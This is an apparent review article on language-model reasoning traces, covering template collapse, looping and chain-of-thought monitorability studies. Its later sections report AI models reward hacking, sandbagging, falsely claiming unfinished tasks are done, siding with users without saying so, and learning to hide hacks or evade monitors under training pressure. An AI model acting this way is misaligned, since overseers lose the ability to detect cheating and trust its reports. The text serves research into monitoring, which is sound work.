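When the model trained on shuffled records found a correct path, the search record it wrote first was never valid for its maze. Yet it did as well as the model trained on correct records, or better. Reinforcement learning widened its lead on the familiar mazes, to 99.5 percent against 89.6 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the records, rather than their meaning, helps the model. In a smaller experiment, models trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled records did worse than those trained on correct ones alone, but accuracy recovered as the shuffled share grew.

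Their experiment doesn't show what the shuffled records contribute. The records may let the model do more computation before it answers, as dots do, or change what it learns during training. The models had also learned no meaning for these tokens from other text, whereas a model pretrained on English has learned what usually follows "Wait". The researchers report largely similar results after fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3-8B, but the task was still finding a path through a maze.

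## When does a model's reasoning stop depending on the problem?

Researchers deliberately trained the models on shuffled maze records, and the models wrote searches unrelated to the maze they had to solve. Reinforcement learning can unintentionally have a similar effect. In one set of experiments, small models' reasoning still varied from attempt to attempt, but it became harder to tell from it which problem they were working on. A model can also repeat itself within a single trace, so that what it writes depends mainly on what it has just written. Repetition and this gradual loss of connection to the problem need different tests, and most of the evidence on both comes from small models.

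### Variety that says nothing about the problem

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call the first failure "template collapse". They studied agents, which are models that act over several turns in an environment such as a puzzle or a web shop and write some reasoning before each action.

Developers often track entropy during this kind of training, here meaning the uncertainty about which trace a model will write. If it falls, the model may have started writing the same thing every time. But developers usually measure it for one problem at a time, so it can't reveal whether traces for different problems differ. Mutual information can, because it measures how much of the uncertainty about the problem disappears once someone has read the trace. With $X$ as the problem and $Z$ as the reasoning, the two quantities add up to the total variety:

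$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the traces across all problems, $H(Z \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains when the problem is known, and $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, or input dependence.

Suppose there are four equally likely problems and eight equally likely traces. Eight equal possibilities amount to 3 bits, since $2^3 = 8$.

| | Total variety, $H(Z)$ | Variety within a problem, $H(Z \mid X)$ | Input dependence, $I(X;Z)$ |
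|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem has its own two traces | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Every problem draws on all eight traces | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

A reader can tell which of the four problems any trace belongs to in the first case, but not in the second. The total variety is the same, but the measure developers usually track has risen from 1 bit to 3, which could be mistaken for healthy exploration. Template collapse is this combination of high variety within each problem and low input dependence. Unlike the similarity between models discussed earlier, it concerns a single model's reasoning about different problems.

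### Guessing which problem a trace belongs to

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test:

1. Let the model write several traces for each problem in a batch.
2. For each trace, compute how probable the model finds that text after each problem in the batch.
3. Assign the trace to the problem that makes it most probable.
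4. Count how often this is the problem that the model was actually solving.

"17 × 12 = 204" is far more probable after the pencil problem than after a question about train timetables, while "Let me work through this step by step" is about equally probable after either. If traces contained only sentences like the second, the test would do no better than chance, or 1.56 percent with 64 problems. A related measure uses the probabilities themselves, comparing a trace's probability after its own problem with its average probability over the batch.

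The researchers mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B. Their seven environments include Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The two mathematics tasks are MetaMathQA, which has word problems and similar questions, and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The last three involve web search, online shopping and programming.

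Without any countermeasure, input dependence declined well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation with task success of +0.39 for their best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Entropy was therefore nearly useless as a guide to success. Mutual information did better but still left about 85 percent of the variation in rank unexplained. The runs also differed in how strictly the researchers filtered the training problems, and filtering tends to raise both input dependence and success, which alone could produce some of the correlation.

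The researchers also cite shorter traces as a sign of collapse, which they saw in all eight training runs they plotted. But only one of the two Sokoban runs lacked the filtering that is supposed to prevent collapse, and traces shrank in both. Shortening can also have other causes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on a single example in which final answers alone earned a high reward. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65 to 48 percent.

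### The proposed cause

An update in this kind of training has two parts. One depends on reward and makes the better attempts at a problem more likely. The other, regularization, applies to every trace regardless of its reward. It usually penalizes drift from the starting model and sometimes adds a bonus for high entropy.

If all attempts at a problem earn nearly the same reward, the first part has little to work with. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on its size,

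$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

where $g_{\text{task}}(x)$ is the reward-driven part of the update for problem $x$, $R$ is the reward and $C$ depends on the model. If the variance of the rewards falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10. Regularization stays the same size, so it dominates the update. The researchers argue that it then wears away the differences between problems. When they sorted training problems by reward variance, the reward-driven part did grow with the variance, and the regularization part stayed flat.

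Their remedy is to update the model only on the problems whose rewards vary most. In the main version, they keep just enough problems to account for 90 percent of the total variance. If four problems have variances of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10 and the update uses only the first two.

To test the causal claim, they trained four separate models on Sokoban, each on one quarter of the problems as ranked by reward variance. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter had a success rate of 21.1 percent and an input-dependence score of 0.95, compared with 11.0 percent and 0.73 for the model trained on the lowest. Reward variance evidently affects both success and input dependence, but the experiment doesn't show that it affects success through its effect on the reasoning.

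There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance that all of them earn the same right-or-wrong reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out. For eight attempts, this is about 66 percent at a success rate of 95 percent, and less than 1 percent at a success rate of 50 percent. A group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing about the task, regardless of what happens to its reasoning. Filtering could therefore raise success just by spending updates on problems that the model can learn from.

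The role of regularization is also doubtful. A penalty for moving away from the starting model should preserve whatever input dependence that model had, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, because it encourages varied reasoning within each problem without requiring the reasoning to differ between problems. Yet the researchers report that input dependence held steady in runs with either kind of regularization as the intervention and fell sharply in the baseline.

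Low reward variance doesn't limit the update in the same way in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Two attempts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same scores as two with rewards of 0 and 1. Low variance therefore leaves the update large but noisy, because a meaningless difference counts as much as a real one. This noise could also harm the reasoning, but not because regularization takes over.

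### How much filtering helped

Wang and colleagues compared the best success rate with and without filtering for several algorithms and models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and the two mathematics tasks. Filtering raised it in 30 of 40 comparisons, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two. The average gains over the nine text-only setups were very uneven:

| Task | Average gain from filtering |
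|---|---|
| Sokoban | 10.7 points |
| MetaMathQA | 3.2 points |
| FrozenLake | 1.5 points |
| Countdown | 0.5 points |

Countdown had little room for improvement, because most of the models already solved more than 95 percent of its problems. The largest gains, of more than 50 points, were on FrozenLake, from a model that can also process images.

Without filtering, Qwen2.5-3B solves between 12 and 24 percent of Sokoban puzzles, depending on the training setup. Filtering raised success on Sokoban in eight of the nine text-only setups, so the benefit there is probably real, but given that variation, a change of one or two points elsewhere means little.

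### Does generic reasoning mean worse reasoning?

Some of the Sokoban runs break the link between input dependence and success.

| Filtering of training problems | Task success | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% |
| By reward variance, main version | 38% | 84% |
| By reward variance, with a different cut-off | 45% | 36% |
| By length | 16% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy, or how recognisable the reasoning was, at the point where each run's success peaked. Accuracy was lowest in the most successful run and highest in the least successful one. Even the unfiltered run was far above chance, so its reasoning had not become fully generic.

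Some loss of input dependence may result from learning. In the example with four problems, suppose the first two need one method and the last two need another. If the model learns this and each pair comes to share four traces, the input dependence drops from 2 bits to 1, even though using the same method within each pair is correct. How much this matters depends on the task. Every long division follows the same steps, but the digits in the trace still identify the problem. In Sokoban, a sound plan such as "push the box down, then right" may fit many boards.

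A high score on the retrieval test doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. The first line of the pencil trace mentions pencils, which could be enough to identify the problem even if the rest were boilerplate. The test also doesn't check whether the answer depends on the text, so a trace can pass even if most of its steps are decorative.

The scores also come from the model's own probabilities. Training changes how the model scores traces as well as how it writes them, so scores from steps 10 and 400 are computed with different versions of the model. The scores depend on the choice of problems too. With eight problems in a batch, a trace can provide at most 3 bits about which one it belongs to, and a batch of near-identical problems makes every trace look generic. Wang and colleagues accept that their measures are proxies and warn against reading them as exact mutual information.

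The clearest evidence that generic reasoning doesn't necessarily ruin a model's answers comes from the models trained on shuffled maze records. Their traces should have depended very little on the input, yet they did no worse than models trained on correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that the length of a trace had little to do with how hard the maze was. But those models never learned to rely on the content of their traces. An agent that relies on its reasoning could see a larger drop in performance when that reasoning becomes generic.

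It is unclear whether any of this applies to the largest reasoning models. Wang and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, apart from one test with 14 billion. Their models wrote hundreds of tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands. Problems that are too easy or too hard produce uniform rewards at any scale, so the conditions for collapse can arise in larger models, but that doesn't establish that their traces become generic as a result.

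### Getting stuck in a loop

One model, asked about the probability that a certain two-letter word contains G, wrote over and over that "the word is the two letters in order". The retrieval test would presumably have matched this trace to its problem easily, but the later text adds almost nothing to the earlier text. If $Z_1$ is the first part of a looping trace and $Z_2$ the rest, $H(Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is close to zero, because anyone who has read the first part can predict the second.

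The trace comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often open-weight models loop on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A response counted as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the rates at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

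| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

Looping was rarer at higher temperatures, which is one reason developers advise against running these models at a temperature of 0. It was more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then kept announcing it with sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

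A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in learning. They trained small models on an artificial task to demonstrate two ways such errors can cause loops. In the task, a walker goes from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal.

In the first version, the walks used for training took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is much easier to learn than working out which branch is correct. A model that can't tell the five branches apart gives each a probability of 0.14, which makes returning the most probable move, so at temperature 0 the model keeps returning to the start. The trained model reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time, although picking a branch at random would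 have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

Restating a known fact may be the equivalent easy move in a mathematics problem. Pipis and colleagues took the two-letter-word trace up to the start of its final loop and had both the student and teacher models continue it. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 look for insights that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in 1 of the student's.

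In the second version of the task, the training walks took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. The model learned to do the same, but with a slight preference for some branches. Its preferred branch stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature 0, the model entered its most visited branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44 percent of cases. At the higher temperatures, the preference hardly mattered and success rose to about 99 percent.

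OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar when it had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and wrote "Wait, let me go back". The "Wait" correctly signalled a problem, but the model then repeated the derivation, including the mistake, and reached the same contradiction several more times.

Once a loop has started, the repetition reinforces itself. Pipis and colleagues added loops to one in a thousand of their artificial training examples. The model trained on this data behaved almost normally at first, but the longer it had been looping, the higher the probability it assigned to another repetition.

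A higher temperature helps a model get out of a loop but doesn't correct what it failed to learn. In a variant of the first task where the training walks sometimes included wrong branches, the model's responses at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial task is much simpler than real reasoning and that other causes probably contribute to real loops.

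### How much of a trace is repetition?

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a looser definition that also covers repetition with small changes. They split each trace at its blank lines and counted a chunk as repeated if the similarity between its embedding and an earlier chunk's was at least 0.99. On GPQA-Diamond, repeated chunks made up 57 to 63 percent of the tokens generated by three small models distilled from R1.

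Those figures are for temperature 0. The next table gives the share of repeated chunks for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0 and at 0.6, which is closer to normal use. The last two columns show how much of the text is repetition after the point in each trace where several repeated chunks first occur in a row.

| Questions | All chunks, temperature 0 | All chunks, temperature 0.6 | After the point, temperature 0 | After the point, temperature 0.6 |
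|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24% | 8% | 98% | 77% |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 11% | 90% | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | 11% | 82% | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 25% | 96% | 43% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models rarely escape once they start repeating themselves. This holds at temperature 0. At 0.6, however, most of the text after the repetition began was new on three of the four sets, so the model usually moved on.

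Cutting a trace off at this point can lower accuracy, because the model may not have given an answer yet. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, accuracy fell from 90 to 78 percent when the researchers only cut the traces, and returned to 90 percent when they let the model write a short ending. With such endings, responses to GPQA-Diamond became 54 percent shorter at temperature 0, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. At 0.6, they became 14 percent shorter and accuracy didn't change.

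Discouraging repetition throughout a response is a worse remedy. A penalty that grows each time a token recurs lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 91 to 44 percent. Repetition is often necessary in mathematical solutions, which have to use the same numbers and symbols many times.

To find the cutting point during generation, Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at each blank line. It was 78 to 94 percent accurate for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This shows only that the activations differ before and after the cutting point, not that the models are "self-aware" of their loops, as Xie and colleagues describe them. The training data labelled everything after the cutting point as repetition, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise text that comes late in a trace.

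### "Wait" before a loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long decimal expansions and logical paradoxes. Every kind of model produced loops of digits, but loops of whole statements came mostly from reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B produced statement loops on 36 percent of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped on about 5 percent of the problems, almost always repeating digits.

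Duan and colleagues see no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' data, looping does fall with size among the Qwen models distilled from R1, from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 56 at 14 billion and 50 at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models show no such trend. Size may therefore matter mainly among models that learned from the same traces.

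A model's reasoning usually repeats in substance before it repeats word for word. The sentences still differ, but their activations begin to cycle through the same few clusters. Words such as "But" and "Wait" then appear unusually often, and the model's attention concentrates on them. Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration drives the loop. Their comparison of looping and normal traces can't rule out that the words are only a symptom, since a model that has stopped making progress might both write "Wait" more often and start to loop. However, the earlier finding that one inserted "wait" makes further ones much more likely suggests that the words contribute to the loop.

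The change comes early enough to serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues could predict 76 percent of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's statement loops from its activations, on average 49 sentences before the repetition began. Their method also raised a false alarm in 28 percent of the traces that never looped.

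## What can a monitor infer from formulaic reasoning?

A monitor, whether a person or a second model, usually reads a trace to answer a particular question, such as whether the model cheated on a test, was swayed by a remark in the prompt, or is sure of its answer. Stock phrases give little evidence about any of these. The rest of the trace is often more useful, mainly when the model could not have done the task without writing down its reasoning.

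*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses this kind of monitoring to catch reward hacking, both in its reasoning models and in the agents it runs internally. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

A trace can mislead its reader in three ways. Suppose the prompt for the pencil problem also includes a note that the teacher thinks the answer is 146.

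- **Idle text:** The model has already settled on 146 but still writes "Hmm, let me make sure". A monitor that takes this for doubt is wrong about the model, though nothing in the trace is false.
- **An omitted cause:** The model takes 146 from the teacher's remark, then writes out a tidy multiplication that never mentions the teacher.
- **Words in an unusual sense:** The model writes "let me double-check" whenever it is about to format its answer. The phrase does tell a reader something, but not what it means in English.

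Guan and colleagues distinguish missing information from information that is present but unreadable to the monitor. This distinction covers the last two cases but not idle text, where the monitor has all the information it needs but infers too much from the text.

Boppana and colleagues explain idle text using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect a cooperative speaker's remarks to be relevant, supported by evidence, clear, and no longer than necessary. Training that rewards the final answer tends to favour relevance and truth, since both help a model reach that answer. It gives a model much less reason to be brief or to mention that it settled on an answer early. Traces therefore tend to stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods, but a reader who assumes that every sentence has a purpose will often be mistaken.

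### How much evidence is a reconsideration?

Boppana and colleagues' counts for R1 make it possible to put a number on this. Their probe was confident throughout 215 of 522 traces, and inflection points occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in those traces and 0.045 in the other 307. If all the traces were equally long, the share of inflection points that came from confident traces would be

$$\frac{215 \times 0.020}{215 \times 0.020 + 307 \times 0.045} = \frac{4.3}{18.1} \approx 24\%$$

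A monitor would initially put the chance that the model was confident throughout a trace at 41 percent. Seeing a reconsideration would lower that to 24 percent, so a reconsideration is weak evidence of doubt.

The confident traces were shorter, which is why the share estimated earlier was closer to 15 percent. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates, 0.045 to 0.020, or 2.25.

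The share of reconsiderations that falsely signal doubt also depends on what the model has been working on. In the table, R1's two rates stay fixed while the share of text from confident traces varies.

| Share of all steps that come from confident traces | Share of inflection points that come from them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 28% (implied by R1's overall rate) | 15% |
| 41% (R1, if traces were equally long) | 24% |
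| 90% | 80% |

A service that mostly handles easy questions would be close to the last row. Four in five of its reconsiderations would come from traces in which the answer was never in doubt, even though the model reconsiders less often in those traces.

The ratio for the bare word "Wait" is probably lower than 2.25, because the labels left out routine announcements of a check. A monitor also can't give every repeated sign the same weight. Two independent reconsiderations would multiply the odds of doubt by about five, but one "wait" makes further ones more likely, so the second is weaker evidence than the first.

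### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test whether a trace omits a cause by planting one in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, before there were reasoning models. They added something that favoured a particular answer, such as the user's own opinion, and compared the model's answers with and without it. If the addition changes the answer but the explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out a cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to reasoning models and found that their traces sometimes leave out such causes. According to Boppana and colleagues, the paper also found that reinforcement learning made traces more faithful at first, but that the improvement levelled off before the traces became fully faithful.

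A monitor can't tell from a single transcript whether the model worked out 146 or took it from the teacher's hint and filled in the steps. In both cases, the trace can restate the problem, solve it, double-check and conclude. Comparing prompts with and without the hint shows how often the hint mattered, but not in which traces.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, work through an example. A multiple-choice question has four options, and the hint is that a Stanford professor has indicated D. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks D 25 percent of the time. With it, the model follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85 percent of the time. The experimenter sees only the 25 and the 85. The smallest share of D answers that the hint must account for is

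$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

although the model was following the hint in 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or about 94 percent, of them.

Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least that minimum share of cases. This is fair, since nobody can prove that more of the answers came from the hint, but it is also lenient. In the example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the traces in which the model followed the hint and still get a perfect score. They therefore recommend questions where the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, so that the minimum share is close to the share of traces that follow the hint.

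Earlier hint experiments on reasoning models, including Chen and colleagues', typically took one deterministic answer per prompt. Guan and colleagues sampled repeatedly, which matters if a model follows a hint only some of the time. They also built hints closer to ordinary use. In one test, Scruples, the model judges whether the author of a real anecdote was in the wrong, and the hint is that the user is the author or has an opinion about the case.

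OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) singles out Scruples as a task where monitors did very badly. A likely reason is that agreeing with someone takes no calculation. A model can weigh both sides in the usual way and agree with the user without writing that the user's opinion mattered.

### Familiar words, unfamiliar meanings

In joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025, Schoen and colleagues discussed traces with odd grammar and words that seemed out of place. The strange words might be noise, private shorthand or a sign that the text no longer carries the reasoning, and a reader can't easily tell which.

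Guan and colleagues test only whether a monitor can still predict what the model did, which avoids the problem of interpretation. If odd wording hides something relevant, the monitor's score falls. This is a sensible test of the whole system, but it doesn't show what a particular word means.

One of their experiments did produce odd vocabulary. They rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces first became much shorter. Monitorability then kept falling while the length held steady, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely here, but they can't quite rule it out.

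A reader can see that an odd word may have an unusual meaning, but can't tell from the phrase alone whether a model has come to use "Let me double-check" in an unusual way. A monitor would have to look at what follows the phrase in many traces. If the model recalculates something after one in ten uses and writes its final answer after the other nine, the phrase mostly indicates that the trace is about to end.

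### Measuring how much a monitor can see

OpenAI's researchers argue that a monitor doesn't need a trace to be fully faithful. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. A model doing long multiplication may skip "2 × 2 = 4" because it can produce the result without writing out the step. This makes the trace slightly unfaithful, but a monitor that can also fill in the result can still follow it. A perfectly faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, so monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor.

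*Monitoring Monitorability* contains 13 evaluations of three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt altered how often the model behaved in a certain way | Signs that the change influenced the model |
| Process | Experts have listed every known way to solve the problem | One of those solutions in the trace |
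| Outcome property | The output shows what the model did, for example passing tests for an impossible coding task, which it can only do by cheating | Signs of that behaviour |

The process test most directly addresses whether a template contains real work. In one problem, the model must calculate a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travelled. Experts listed three ways to solve it, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of these methods, so the method should appear in the trace. But the test has no true negatives, because a wrong answer may come from a correct method and an arithmetic error. A monitor that approved every trace would therefore score perfectly. To guard against this, the researchers also gave their monitor handmade traces that it should reject.

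The main score multiplies two rates,

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that flags everything scores zero, whereas F1, the measure in several earlier studies, would give it about 0.95 if 90 percent of the cases had the property. Process tests use TPR alone, and intervention tests use a variant built on the lenient sensitivity described above.

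The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it is more suitable for comparing models than for deciding whether to believe a particular alarm. In the invented example from the discussion of planted mistakes, "wait" and similar words followed 60 percent of faulty openings and 20 percent of correct ones before training, and 90 and 40 percent after. A monitor that treated these words as an alarm would score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 before training and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 after. But if only 5 percent of openings contain a mistake, the share of alarms that are right falls from about 14 percent to about 11 percent.

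### What the evaluations found

In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking could monitor most of the reasoning models they tested fairly well, but not perfectly. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so the results may overstate how easy OpenAI's own traces are to monitor.

Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor, despite evidence that much of a long trace is idle. A monitor looking for a cheat or a hint needs to find it mentioned only once, and each additional paragraph is another chance for that. A redundant paragraph, such as a third check of the same sum, only adds reading time. A trace can therefore help a monitor find what influenced the model even when it is a poor guide to when the model settled on its answer.

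The researchers also trained models of different sizes. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more total computation. They call this extra computation, or the slight loss of capability that may come with it, a "monitorability tax". They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Most of the evaluations were released in April 2026, along with a correction to the intervention tests. The original method kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect. With 30 answers per condition, the hint will seem to have a positive effect by chance on about half of the problems where it has no real effect, and a monitor then gets a lower score for failing to detect an influence that wasn't there. The new method uses 60 percent of the answers to choose the problems and the rest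 to score the monitor.

The correction overturned one result, that monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during one of OpenAI's large training runs. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, and the remaining cases were mostly noise. Other developers have begun to use the method, including its two-stage filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, and finds them equal on the process tests.

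### When the task needs the text

The best argument for reading traces is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, they have to be in the trace in some usable form. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) sums up this argument in its title.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a hard science question in one subject, such as chemistry, while making its reasoning look as if it were about another, such as biology. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't evade a monitor this way without becoming significantly less accurate.

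The argument fits the weaker results in Guan and colleagues' study. In one set of tasks, the tools fail or essential information is missing, and the model misbehaves by claiming to have finished when it hasn't. They found that some traces from these tasks contained no evidence the monitor could have used. The model can tell this lie without reasoning about it first, and it can side with the user in Scruples the same way.

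It also fits the probe results, which differed between R1's traces on easy and hard multiple-choice questions. A monitor can therefore trust a trace more when the model would fail without it, but only the part of the trace that the task requires. A hard programming problem forces a model to write down its algorithm, but the decision to tamper with a test may take a single step and never appear in the trace.

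The amount of reasoning a model needs to write down also changes from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that takes people 30.9 minutes. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Even so, a newer model may not need a trace that an older one did, and the steps in that trace would then be weaker evidence of how the newer model reached its answer.

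### Legibility in a recent model

UK AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its traces are still generally understandable, but they contain more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute expects that some, but not all, of these phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. Early evidence suggests that the reasoning may become harder to understand later in long tasks.

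Compression removes stock phrases along with other words, but doesn't necessarily make a trace harder to check. In one trace in the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol tries to work out an instruction about capital letters, then does the physics in a single line, "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". The line has no restatement or "Wait", but anyone who knows the physics can verify it. The model was apparently trying to get around the instruction, so this isn't its normal style. Compression may also remove the words that connect one step to the next, or a remark that would have revealed a motive.

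OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its traces. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting significantly lower scores "across most output token lengths", so shorter traces can't be the whole explanation. When OpenAI told it to hide what it was doing, Astra evaded monitors more often than its predecessor did, especially monitors that saw only its reasoning. As Emmons and colleagues' argument would predict, OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

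In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the models of the time could rarely follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On a test of this kind by UK AISI, Astra complied in 93 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent, with much less control over long stretches of reasoning. A model that can write its traces in a requested style could presumably also write reassuring checks on request. But a model that can control its reasoning is not necessarily hard to monitor. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on which instruction and which monitoring test the researchers compared.

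### What happens when training penalises the words

If stock phrases are mostly clutter, developers might want to train them away. Google analysed a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, and the run shows what can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the traces over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

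Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, following the 26 percent figure, 126 at the end. (This is a rough conversion, because the figure counts suspicious features and not confirmed hacks.)

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The use of suspicious words fell much faster than that, so the model was probably also discussing many of its remaining hacks in milder terms. Anyone who measured cheating by counting those words would have concluded that it had more than halved. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on its reasoning caused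 the change.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light pressure from the monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under too much pressure, agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating at a significant rate.

A penalty on "Wait" would differ from these cases because a filler phrase earns no reward, so a model can drop it without hiding anything. The small Qwen model did so when reinforcement learning removed its planted "Wait". A model under pressure has a reason to keep taking a shortcut and stop writing about it, because the shortcut earns reward. Narrow penalties don't always reduce monitorability much either. When Guan and colleagues penalised traces for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, monitorability fell slightly on only one of their 13 evaluations,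 perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training.

A penalty on a stock word applies to every use of it, whether the word is filler, reports trouble or starts a useful check. If training penalizes sounding unsure, a model that has to answer despite being unsure can comply by sounding certain, and the monitor loses a weak but somewhat informative sign. A length penalty carries a related risk because it rewards a model for cutting whatever the answer doesn't depend on, which may include the only mention of a hint.

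Google DeepMind's researchers don't rule out all training on traces. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, they mention a framework for determining when it is safe and an automatic rater that checks whether traces remain readable. A simpler option for stock phrases is to have software collapse the formulaic passages when it displays a trace and keep the full text for the monitor. This makes the trace easier to read without training the model.

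### Reading a formulaic trace

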